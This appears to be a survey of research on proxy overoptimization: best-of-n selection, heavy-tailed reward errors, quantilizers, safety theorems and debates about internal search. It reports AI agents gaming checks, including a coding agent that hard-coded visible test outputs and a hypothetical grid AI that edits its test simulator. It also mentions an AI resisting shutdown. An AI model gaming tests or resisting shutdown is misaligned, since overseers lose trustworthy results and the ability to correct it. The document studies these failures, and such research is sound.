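Some of the lower true scores don't reflect obvious harm. In the epidemic simulation, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept hospital use and average restrictions low. Their true score fell because it included the political damage from restricting people before many cases were visible. In Riverraid, a proxy that rewarded staying alive without shooting caused no drop in the true score, since surviving longer also earned points in the real game.

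Pan and colleagues also varied training time, the precision of the agents' actions and the quality of their observations. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration lowered the true score while the proxy score stayed about the same. None of these changes isolates search, because a larger network, for example, might search more or might have better heuristics.

A more recent jump came from longer tasks, with the strength of selection unchanged. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests language model agents on chains of linked tasks and counts how often they exploit flaws in the scoring. The rate rises sharply when chains reach five tasks, then levels off. The paper attributes the rise to agents no longer checking their own work at that length, which makes them more likely to take shortcuts. The rate increases much more steeply with length in models trained mainly by reinforcement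 learning to reason, and it is near zero in several models with broader safety training.

### Errors with heavy tails

Developers often try to prevent overoptimization by penalizing KL divergence from the original model. Whether this works depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the original model's proxy scores have a heavy tail, another model can reach any average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

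Suppose the chance that the proxy overrates an answer by more than t points is 1/t². It then overrates one answer in a trillion by more than a million points. A model that gives such an answer once in 100,000 attempts raises its average proxy score by at least 10 points, while diverging from the original model by only 0.00015 nats. The other 99,999 answers are the same as before, so true quality hardly changes. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, raising the average error by 10 points would take a divergence of at least 50 nats.

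The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for the theorem's result, since true quality ends up about where it started. If the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, were consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings that would get undeservedly high scores from the larger model. By their calculation, using the best string 1 percent of the time would have required about 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. They warned that future proxies might have heavier tails, because many real quantities do.

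Best-of-n is less exposed to this problem because it can't make any answer more than n times as likely. With 1,000 candidates, the one-in-a-trillion answers above would still appear less than once in a billion attempts. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for one family of heavy-tailed rewards, the average reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of ln n. It also proves that limiting Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more than KL divergence does, keeps the proxy reward bounded where limiting KL divergence can fail to do so.

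Light-tailed errors are not enough to make selection safe if the errors are related to true quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) gives an example in which the most overrated outcomes also tend to be the worst. In this example, strong selection drives true quality towards zero, and does so faster when the errors have a lighter tail.

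### More answers from newer models

Gao and colleagues used another model's scores as the true objective, so their results might have reflected peculiarities of that model. Later experiments showed the same peak when the true objective was a correct answer. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a reward model to choose among up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model. They then reduced the scores of unusual answers. To detect these, they trained a small network on ordinary answers to school mathematics problems to predict the reward model's internal activations. They treated large prediction errors as a sign that an answer was unusual.

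| Percentage correct | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Varied reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, at its peak | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Reward model, 512 answers | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty, 512 answers | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone, 512 answers | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On the varied reasoning problems, choosing among 512 answers with the reward model alone cut accuracy to a tenth of its peak. The decline was far steeper than in the illustrative curve, where choosing among 60,000 candidates kept most of the gain. On the two problem sets that the penalty had not been trained on, choosing the most ordinary answer worked better than choosing the one with the highest combined score.

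In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that with an imperfect reward model, best-of-n can get worse once the number of candidates passes a critical point. They also designed a selection rule that does not get worse as the number of candidates grows. Like a limit on Rényi divergence, this rule strongly discourages large increases in the probability of any one answer. The decline therefore results from choosing the top-rated answer regardless of how unusual it is, and developers can avoid it without reducing the number of candidates.

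Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design with larger models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons used to train each proxy from 600 to 300,000, then tested best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates. The highest gold score grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, this 500-fold increase in comparisons would raise the peak gain by only 40 percent.

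For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain. The theory behind the formula assumes that quality is normally distributed and implies that the useful number of candidates grows at most roughly in proportion to the amount of comparison data. Aouad and colleagues focused on the height of the peak and did not measure how quickly each curve fell afterward.

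### Repeated selection along a chain of reasoning

Step-by-step search is closer than best-of-n to what an internal search would do, because it applies the proxy repeatedly to partial answers instead of once to finished ones. In mathematics, researchers use a process reward model, which scores each step, to choose which partial solutions a beam search continues.

Selecting more strongly for a flawed objective works best in moderation. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that beam search beat best-of-n on small compute budgets but fell behind it on large ones. Some of the beam search solutions ended in repetitive steps that scored well but added nothing. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also found that guided search started ahead of repeated sampling but lost its lead as the number of samples grew.

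The 2024 study found signs of overoptimization on easy problems and continued gains on moderately difficult ones, whereas the 2025 study found larger losses on difficult and unfamiliar problems. Guidance is more valuable on hard problems, where the model rarely finds a correct solution by itself, but the scores may also be less reliable there.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyzes how these errors arise. At each step, some partial solutions can still lead to the right answer and others are dead ends. A search that keeps only the top-rated option fails if the proxy overrates even one dead end enough to rank it above every workable option. Each further step adds another chance of this error. Keeping more partial solutions reduces the risk, because the proxy must then overrate several dead ends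 at once for the search to fail, but it does not remove it.

Joo and Klabjan addressed this problem by keeping partial solutions that scored well and differed from one another. This improved the guided search by 17 to 35 percent on average without changing the reward model. Developers can therefore make a deep search less sensitive to its heuristic's mistakes without improving the heuristic.

### Coding agents and hidden tests

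AI agents that write software usually optimize for passing tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a simple data reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would. The gap between the two pass rates measures how much the visible tests overstate the program's quality.

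An outer search program had the agents write successive versions and used the visible tests to decide which to develop. In one run, an agent wrote a genuine C compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. A later version stored the correct outputs for the visible test programs in a table and looked them up. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search program selected it over the genuine compiler.

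More search did not reliably close the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates, and in several settings the worst gaps grew as the search continued. The gap can widen while both rates rise, so a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean worse software. The compiler is a clearer example of overoptimization because its hidden score fell from 43 percent to zero. Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, the agents wrote features that worked separately but not together.

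More capable models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, whereas Pan and colleagues found the opposite in five of their nine cases. In their traffic simulation, the highest proxy score required keeping cars off the highway. In SpecBench, a program that does the task properly can pass every visible test, and a more capable model is better able to write one. Greater capability can therefore reduce overoptimization when doing the task properly also earns a top score.

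Improving the visible tests gave mixed results. Adding tests that combined features cut the gap on a database task from 35 percentage points to 9, but richer tests widened the gap on the compiler task by 25 points.

### What carries over to internal search

In all these experiments, the selection happens outside the network or during its training. The basic effect should also occur inside a network, because an internal search that compares more plans is more likely to pick one that it overrates, as MuZero apparently did when it compared every available action. A better proxy should help there too, since a search with an accurate objective has fewer errors to exploit.

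The numerical results do not apply to networks that search internally. Best-of-n draws independent candidates from a known distribution, so researchers can calculate d exactly. Nobody knows how many candidates a network compares internally, or what it would do without that search. The parts of a network that propose and evaluate plans also develop together, so training may correct some of the errors that would otherwise mislead the search, but only those that affect performance in training.

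The harm in these experiments is also limited. A mathematics answer can't score worse than wrong, and the stopped cars exist only in a simulation. An agent with real influence could cause losses that none of these scores would measure. Gao and colleagues also noted that their models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their curves might not hold for models that were.

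A guided search can also apply much stronger selection than these experiments tested. The earlier eight-step planner makes about 105,000 evaluations, less than twice the number of candidates in the largest test by Gao and colleagues, yet it finds the best of 656 billion plans if its heuristic works. Best-of-n would need a d of about 5.1 to select as strongly, which is past the point where the illustrative curve returns to zero. Gao and colleagues tested best-of-n only up to a d of about 3.2, so we can't tell from their results whether that plan would be good or bad.

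## Mathematical results on how much optimization is safe

A theorem can cover any amount of selection, including more than researchers could test in experiments, as long as its assumptions hold. The most useful theorems here concern agents that pick from the better actions in a trusted set and agents that optimize a flawed objective as far as possible.

### Picking from the top of a trusted distribution

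Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, presented the quantilizer at a workshop in 2016. A quantilizer is an agent that ranks actions by a proxy objective, then picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution instead of taking the highest-ranked action. The base distribution gives each action's default probability, such as how often people would take it. If the base distribution is human behavior and q is 0.01, the agent picks from the 1 percent of human actions that rank highest on the proxy.

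MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective ignores whether it causes a crash. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action a. Nobody has to know what this cost is, but it can't be negative. Let p(a) be the action's probability in the base distribution and P(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Picking from the top fraction q makes an action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so:

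P(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action a

sum of P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of p(a)c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If one ordinary action in a million would crash the market, and a crash counts as a harm of 1, the base distribution's expected harm is 10⁻⁶.

| Bits of selection | Fraction q | Upper limit on expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.000001 |
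| 5 | 1 in 32 | 0.00003 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.001 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1.05 |

Each bit of optimization doubles the upper bound on the chance of a crash. At 20 bits the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing, but the mathematics gives no earlier point at which danger begins. A threshold appears only when someone decides what risk is tolerable, and it is then log₂(tolerable risk / base risk) bits. The threshold is 6.6 bits if a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash is acceptable, and 13.3 bits if 1 in 100 is. Setting it correctly also requires knowing the base risk, and underestimating that risk by a factor of a thousand makes the threshold about ten bits too high.

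The bound describes the worst case, in which every action that would crash the market is also among the most profitable. If profit were unrelated to crashes, the risk would stay at one in a million no matter how small q became.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee gets a higher expected proxy score. The guarantee fails if a strategy makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as before, because all the hidden cost might lie in that action. Under this cap, the best strategy is to give the top-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows, which is what a quantilizer does. Best-of-n satisfies the same cost bound, with n in place of 1/q, but gets a slightly lower expected proxy score. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, best-of-1,000 averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and a quantilizer with a q of 1 in 1,000 averages 3.37.

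A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection than quantilization, as with the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied. If a crash has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution, a ten-bit quantilizer keeps that chance below about 1 in 1,000. An agent allowed ten bits of KL divergence from the same distribution could raise it to 55 percent.

### Where the guaranteed value peaks

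The hidden cost can also be the amount by which the proxy overrates an action. Suppose proxy scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy overrates ordinary actions by 0.001 on average. The quantilizer's average true score is then at least its average proxy score minus 0.001/q.

| Fraction q | Average proxy score | Largest possible average overrating | Guaranteed true score |
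|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.75 | 0.01 | 1.74 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.67 | 0.10 | 2.57 |
| 1 in 300 | 3.02 | 0.30 | 2.72 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.37 | 1.00 | 2.37 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.96 | 10.00 | −6.04 |

The guarantee is best at a fraction of about 1 in 300, or a little over eight bits. It rises and falls much like the gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured, but it is a worst-case bound rather than an observed result. With a proxy ten times as accurate, the best fraction would be about 1 in 2,600, which allows three more bits.

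### Many decisions in a row

The bound can weaken very quickly when an agent makes more than one decision, as most do. If the planner with 30 options at each of eight steps ranks complete plans and picks from the top tenth, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely, and a baseline harm of 10⁻⁶ rises to at most 10⁻⁵. If it picks from the top tenth of the options at every step, a plan can become 10⁸ times as likely, so the bound rises to 100 and guarantees nothing.

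The step-by-step planner is safer if the harm from each step doesn't depend on the other steps. Each step then does at most ten times as much harm as before, and so does the whole plan. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses an assumption of this kind to extend quantilizers to problems with many steps, and gives a polynomial-time method for computing the best policy.

However, it can be a serious mistake to assume that the harm from each action is independent of the other actions. In one thought experiment, a trading program decides every minute whether to buy or sell a share, and each choice is at most twice as likely as it would be by default. Another computer records the choices as ones and zeros, then runs them as a program after a million minutes. No single trade does any harm, but the full sequence could be the code of a dangerous AI.

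### When the guarantee does not apply

How much protection the bound gives depends on the base distribution. MIRI argued in its announcement that a quantilizer would be unlikely to hand its task to a more ruthless agent, since people rarely do such things. If they would do so one time in a billion, a ten-bit quantilizer would do so at most about one time in a million. An agent that accepts any good enough action lacks this protection, because building a maximizer might well be good enough. But the bound offers little protection if dangerous strategies are fairly common in the base distribution. One critic compared a quantilizer with n bits of selection to a perfect optimizer that must describe its strategy in n bits, and a harmful strategy might have a short description.

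The bound also leaves out hidden benefits. Suppose the hidden effects of ordinary actions include losses averaging 1,000 and benefits averaging 1,000, which cancel out. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth could raise the average loss to 10,000 and eliminate the benefits.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the strategy with the best guarantee depends on whether hidden losses and hidden benefits are limited. If losses can be of any size but benefits are limited, a quantilizer has the best guarantee. If losses are limited but benefits are not, a quantilizer can still suffer the largest possible loss, so either optimizing the proxy fully or copying people exactly has a better guarantee. If both can be of any size, only copying people exactly has any guarantee.

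Carey also tried the method on three simple computer games with flawed proxies. In one, video pinball, a fully optimizing agent can score points endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the true objective penalizes. Quantilizers trained on recordings of human play did better than full optimization in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in a game where the agent controls a hopping robot. The best quantilizer there copied the top 1 percent of recordings. In pinball, the only game covered by the guarantee, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, and a network trained on 380 recordings only approximates one.

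### A catastrophe as a fall below doing nothing useful

Taylor's bound limits how much worse selection can make behavior that starts out safe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead analyzes an agent that knows exactly how its world works and completely optimizes a proxy. The proxy scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about.

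They define catastrophe by comparing an uninformed policy with an uninformed objective. An uninformed policy is a way of acting chosen with no knowledge of the world or of what people want. For example, a robot controlled by a random network falls over and lies there. It achieves nothing, but the world around it stays much the same. An uninformed objective is a goal chosen with no such knowledge and then pursued with full competence. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.

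True rewards range from −1 to 1. Let V₀ be the best average true reward an uninformed policy can get. Let v be the best average from optimizing an uninformed objective, plus half the standard deviation of that result. Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold V between v and V₀, and call performance below V catastrophic. They expect v to be close to zero and V₀ to be well above it.

Their example is an AI that maintains the software of an electricity grid. An AI that does nothing leaves the grid as it is, and one that acts at random would probably never get a change accepted. A highly capable AI that minimizes the number of outages might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns and loosen the limits that trigger them. It might then edit the simulator that tests its code, so that the tests still pass.

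The theorem assumes a gap between V₀ and v. Without it, no threshold could lie between them, and the theorem would not apply. The robot example makes this assumption plausible for an extremely capable agent that can reshape its world, but the assumption is less plausible for a chess program that can only move pieces.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues prove that if full optimization of a proxy stays above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about what people want:

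(1/α) × [V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))]

Here α is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its world could bring the outcome about, averaged over the worlds the agent might be in.

Suppose V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and α is 10⁻⁶. The bracket is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), which is 2.82 − 0.49, or 2.33 bits. Dividing by α gives about 2.3 million bits.

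A simplified case shows where these numbers come from. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is good, and the outcomes fall into a million groups. Only one group will be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will choose the top-rated outcome in that group, so the proxy has to put good outcomes at the top of groups in general. Raising the chance that a group's top-rated outcome is good from 1 percent to 50 percent takes at least 2.33 bits of information. Information about one group doesn't help with another, so a million groups take at least 2.33 million bits.

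A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit of information, so a proxy learned from such choices would need at least 2.3 million of them. That is nearly eight times as many as in the largest proxy dataset that Aouad and colleagues used, but 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, less than the plain text of many novels. Meeting this minimum doesn't make a proxy safe.

Attainability has by far the largest effect on the result. If α is 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁶, the proxy needs 2.3 billion bits. Lowering v from 0.01 to 10⁻⁶ raises the bracket only from 2.3 to 9.0 bits.

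Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the grid software. A full description of one outcome, including all future logs and requests, might take terabytes, and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But by their derivation, the bracket in their formula grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If one outcome in a million is safe, picking one out takes about 20 bits, even if describing it in full takes a terabyte. The bracket would reach terabytes only if safe outcomes were extremely rare.

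### If one good outcome says something about another

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, knowing that a year without blackouts is good would not help predict the reward of a year that differs from it by one line in a log file. People's preferences are not independent in this way, since the sentence "avoid blackouts" covers an enormous number of outcomes in a few dozen bits.

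To allow for this, Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known clusters. Outcomes in a cluster are equally good, and different clusters are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that α is now the chance that a capable agent can reach some outcome in the most attainable cluster. They argue that this makes little difference, because a cluster is no easier to reach than a single outcome if each action's result is certain and the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable.

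That assumption is too strong for large clusters. Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 outcomes and each is attainable with probability 1 in 1,000. If either all of them are attainable or none are, α is 0.001, and with the earlier values of V and v the proxy needs at least 2,330 bits. If they are attainable independently, the agent can reach at least one 63 percent of the time, and the minimum falls below 4 bits. Real cases probably lie between these extremes. A cluster such as "the grid runs normally all year" contains so many outcomes that a capable agent could reach one in almost any circumstances.

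If the minimum is low, the theorem no longer rules out a safe proxy, though one may still be hard to write. The argument is most convincing where people's preferences have many unrelated parts and nobody can tell in advance which parts will matter.

The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its world. In the simplified case, a designer who could wait to see which group was attainable would have to describe only that group, and the minimum would fall from 2.33 million bits to 2.33 bits. Marklund and colleagues recommend work on agents that keep learning what people want while they act. An agent that makes many decisions could still have to ask the designer many questions, but the designer would not have to answer any about situations that never arise.

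### Goldilocks' law

If full optimization is catastrophic and doing nothing is useless, some amount in between might be both safe and useful. Marklund and colleagues call their result about this Goldilocks' law. Their agent starts from the uninformed policies that look best in advance, each with equal probability. It then changes these probabilities to maximize

λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from the starting probabilities

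where λ is the optimization pressure. At zero pressure the agent keeps the starting probabilities, and its average true reward is V₀. They prove that however few bits a designer may convey, as long as the number is above zero, there is some proxy within that limit and some pressure above zero for which the average true reward exceeds V₀. The only other condition is that some of the starting policies may in fact be better than others.

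Their proof constructs the proxy by shrinking the true reward by a factor η and adding random noise. At very low pressure, the average true reward is then about

V₀ + λ × η × (variance of true reward among the starting policies)

Since η and the variance are both positive, a little optimization pressure must raise the average true reward. Suppose there are two starting policies, one worth 0.6 and the other 0.4, and nobody knows which is which. Then V₀ is 0.5 and the variance is 0.01. With an η of 0.1 and a λ of 0.1, the average true reward rises to about 0.5001.

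The law therefore proves that a safe and useful amount of optimization exists, but the proof covers only the slope at zero pressure. It doesn't show how far the pressure can rise before the true reward falls, or whether the gain is ever large enough to matter. It also applies to a proxy constructed for the proof, whose errors are pure noise. With a proxy written by a real designer, the true reward could fall from the start.

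Combining the two results gives a threshold of sorts. Suppose all policies look equally good in advance, so that raising the pressure without limit leads to full optimization. Suppose also that the noisy proxy carries too few bits to be safe. Optimizing the proxy then gives an average true reward above V₀ at some low pressure and below V at high enough pressure. Because the reward changes smoothly with pressure, it must cross V somewhere in between, and performance there becomes catastrophic by this definition. The crossing point depends on the proxy and on where the designer sets V. The reward need not drop abruptly there, and it could cross V more than once.

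### When a proxy leaves out something that matters

Both results use probabilities and bits. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks when maximizing a proxy is harmful in a simpler model that uses neither. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell introduced this model in 2020. In it, the state of the world is a list of features, such as the amounts of happiness and beauty. Every feature has a minimum, and raising any of them uses limited resources. The proxy counts only some of the features.

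If an agent maximizes the proxy, every feature that the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum. The proof is that if such a feature were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it, spend the freed resources on a feature that the proxy counts, and get a higher score.

In Neth's example, true value is happiness plus beauty (x + y), the proxy is happiness alone (x), and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Suppose the world starts with x = y = 3 and the agent uses up spare resources before it takes any from beauty.

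| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The final 6 percent increase in the proxy, from 4.00 to 4.25, destroys 29 percent of the true value. If the world had started with only 2 of each, for a true value of 4, the same final state would have been a slight improvement.

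Neth therefore separates two conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** every best possible state has some of at least one feature that the proxy leaves out. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best possible state, although it may still improve on the present.
- **Actual Balance:** the world now has more than the minimum of some feature that the proxy leaves out, and every possible state with only the minimum of that feature is worse than the present. Maximizing the proxy then eventually does more harm than leaving things alone.

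Both starting points in the example meet the first condition, but only the world that starts with 3 of each meets the second.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had used a different condition, which Neth finds too weak because it implies harm only if the minimum of some neglected feature is low enough. In the example, the world that starts with 2 of each avoids harm because the minimum is zero. Neth also finds the condition too strong because it excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly fail in such cases.

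Actual Balance is easier to check than the assumptions of Marklund and colleagues because it requires only a ranking of states. A hospital manager who rewards short waiting times can ask whether any waiting time, however short, would make up for the worst possible care. If none would, and care is now better than the worst possible, pursuing short waits without limit will end badly. Both arguments rest on a similar premise, that the present is much better than what a competent agent would produce if it ignored something important.

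Neth's result also holds only in the long run. It doesn't show how soon the true value falls, because the model makes no assumption about the path an agent takes. Neth suggests stopping when things start to get worse, which requires only a sense of the direction of change. That can still be hard to judge when harm is delayed or has other causes, and an AI system might resist being switched off.

### Selection can be limited without limiting search

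None of these theorems contains a term for depth or breadth. Taylor's bound and Goldilocks' law measure how far an agent's choices depart from a default. Choosing that default is difficult, as it is when measuring search in bits. Two quantilizers with the same q and the same base distribution have the same bound, even if one ranks plans by looking one step ahead and the other by looking fifty. The deeper search ranks plans more accurately, which may bring the agent closer to the worst case but can't take it past the bound. In Goldilocks' law, the agent knows the consequences of every policy at any pressure, and the penalty limits what it does with that knowledge.

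A small search can also depart far from the default. A program that compares only two plans has almost no breadth, but if the base distribution would produce one of them only once in a billion times, reliably choosing that plan is a departure of about 30 bits. With a base cost of 10⁻⁶, Taylor's bound would then allow any outcome.

If the default is a trained network's usual behavior, as in best-of-n, the bound accounts only for selection applied from outside the network. If the network already searches internally for ways to score well on a bad objective, the default's expected harm includes the harm from that search, and a quantilizer with zero bits of selection would reproduce all of it.

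## Arguments over whether dangerous search begins at a threshold

Taylor's bound gives no natural threshold at which danger begins. Some writers on AI safety think there is one, and that a system crosses it when it starts to search in a particular way. Others think that there is no threshold, that it differs for every task, or that search is the wrong thing to look at. Most of these arguments come from essays and online discussions, but experiments can test some of their predictions.

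### Search that accepts any goal

*What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (Wentworth, 2022) defines a general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. The process doesn't have to generate and compare complete plans, and Wentworth thinks people mostly don't plan that way. For example, someone fitting a grocery trip into a busy week starts with the scarcest thing, a free hour. There are a dozen stores, so the location can wait. Frozen food has to get home quickly, so the free hour should be at the end of the day. Each of these thoughts rules out a huge number of plans without examining any of them.

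Such a search is retargetable, meaning that the same procedure will pursue a different goal if given one. Wentworth argues that this is useful even to a system with a single goal, because planning breaks a goal into smaller ones. A program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle needs a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which it can find with the same procedure. Many heuristics also carry over between goals, since they depend more on the surroundings than on the goal. A person with a full calendar should look for free time first, whether planning a meeting, a workout or a vacation.

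One argument for a threshold is that a system could learn many heuristics one by one, each useful only in a narrow routine, and then learn a general search that could apply all of them to any goal. Wentworth raises the possibility that its capabilities would then jump. *Searching for Search* calls general-purpose search the most concerning kind of internal optimization. Being able to change the search's goal might also provide a remedy, because developers who found the part of a network that holds the goal could replace it.

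The definition's weak point is the phrase "fairly broad". A route planner accepts millions of destinations but can't plan a meal. Oliver Sourbut objected that the definition seems to include the standard formula for fitting a line to data, which accepts any set of data and returns the best line without considering an alternative. Neither the route planner nor the formula is dangerous. If generality means the number of kinds of goal a system can handle, it could also grow one kind at a time.

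A sudden jump requires general search to appear all at once, after the heuristics, and the arguments for general search don't show that it would. Wentworth argued that training favors compact solutions. Ivan Vendrov replied that ordinary training favors small parameter values, which is not the same as favoring short programs, although the rest of Wentworth's argument made him expect internal search more than before. Thane Ruthenis added that agents in the real world meet problems they could not have memorized, which pushes them to become general. That is a reason to expect general search eventually, whether or not it comes suddenly. In the Sokoban networks, planning improved over millions of training steps, but those networks had only one kind of goal.

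### Working out an answer or recalling one

Beren Millidge instead draws the line between direct and amortized optimization, in Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. Direct optimization works out the best answer afresh in each new situation, as a chess engine's tree search does. Amortized optimization learns from many solved examples to go straight from a situation to an answer, which spreads the computation used in training over every later use. The searchless chess network is mostly amortized, since it learned to reproduce evaluations that Stockfish had already computed.

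With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best possible answer, while an amortized one would give the answer that its training examples make most probable. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 on how to make AI safe. No such book is in the training data, so a model that only predicts text would produce what people today might guess the book contains. Making the model better at prediction would make the guesses more realistic, but not more correct.

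Millidge concludes that direct and amortized optimizers carry different risks. A direct optimizer with enough computing power can behave in ways completely unlike its past behavior, while an amortized one should stay close to the examples it was trained on. If those examples contain little dangerous behavior, more computing power should make the amortized optimizer safer, and the main risk is that it generalizes from them wrongly.

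Millidge doesn't expect advanced AI to rely purely on direct or amortized optimization. AlphaGo used learned heuristics to guide a tree search, and people act from habit until a problem is hard enough that they need to plan. He thinks a mostly amortized mixture is most likely, and he counts step-by-step written reasoning as a basic form of direct optimization. The difference in kind then becomes a difference in proportion, and he doesn't say what proportion would be dangerous.

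Critics also doubt that amortized optimization is as safe as Millidge suggests. One commenter complained that he addresses only in a postscript the possibility that a direct optimizer could form inside an amortized network. Millidge argues there that a fixed number of steps makes a powerful direct optimizer difficult to build, but another commenter replied that nobody knows what structure a direct optimizer needs. A third argued that an agent learning by trial and error would use extra computing power to gather more experience, and would eventually find harmful solutions and learn those too. Removing them from its data could be as hard as keeping a search away from them.

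Gao and colleagues tested both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n is direct optimization because it uses the reward model for every answer, while reinforcement learning amortizes the optimization during training. Both eventually lowered the true score, so amortizing the optimization did not protect against a flawed objective.

### Where heuristics end and search begins

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* describes two kinds of optimization that are hard to separate cleanly. A selection process can try any option, see how good it is and try another. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, follows one path through the world and can't go back.

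The more time or other resources it takes to evaluate an option, the more a search depends on its heuristic. Suppose a program has an hour to choose a design. If testing a design takes a millisecond, it can test 3.6 million and keep the best. If testing takes a minute, it can test only 60, so it needs a good idea of where to look. If testing takes an hour, it can test only one, and the result depends almost entirely on the heuristic that proposed it. Demski agrees that a search becomes pure control as the resources needed for each evaluation grow without limit.

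*Searching for Searching for Search* adds that a thermostat with a fixed rule could count as a search over two options, "up" and "down". In a neural network the boundary is even less clear, because a forward pass can only approximate an open-ended search with a series of heuristics. The essay lists ten operations that a search might combine, including generating, eliminating, comparing and merging options. It then gives a definition broad enough to cover them all, but calls that definition useless because it doesn't help researchers work out what to look for in a network.

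*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a training program for alignment researchers, compares a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster probably relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower analysis rather than searching a tree of moves. The essay predicts that networks will contain a messy stack of such heuristics with some search-like parts. GPT-3 would then do slightly more internal optimization than GPT-2, and GPT-4 more still, without a sudden jump from no search to full search. According to the essay, the ability to plan over long periods raises the risk most, and that ability also varies by degree.

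Some of the essay's predictions can be tested. One is that a network trained on small optimization problems, such as choosing which items to pack under a weight limit, won't rediscover the standard algorithms. Another is that networks that solve mazes won't either. The path-finding networks trained by Saparov and colleagues count against the strong form of this prediction, since a six-layer transformer learned one general procedure, although only from carefully chosen examples. The Sokoban network also applies one procedure repeatedly, but it is recurrent, and the essay excludes recurrent designs from its argument.

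A commenter on the essay cited another experiment, in which a 12-layer transformer was given examples of an unknown function and had to predict further values. It did about as well as a small network trained on the same examples for 5,000 steps. A 12-layer pass can't run 5,000 steps in sequence, so the transformer must have used a shorter method that still worked for a wide range of functions. A fixed stack of layers can therefore implement a quite general method.

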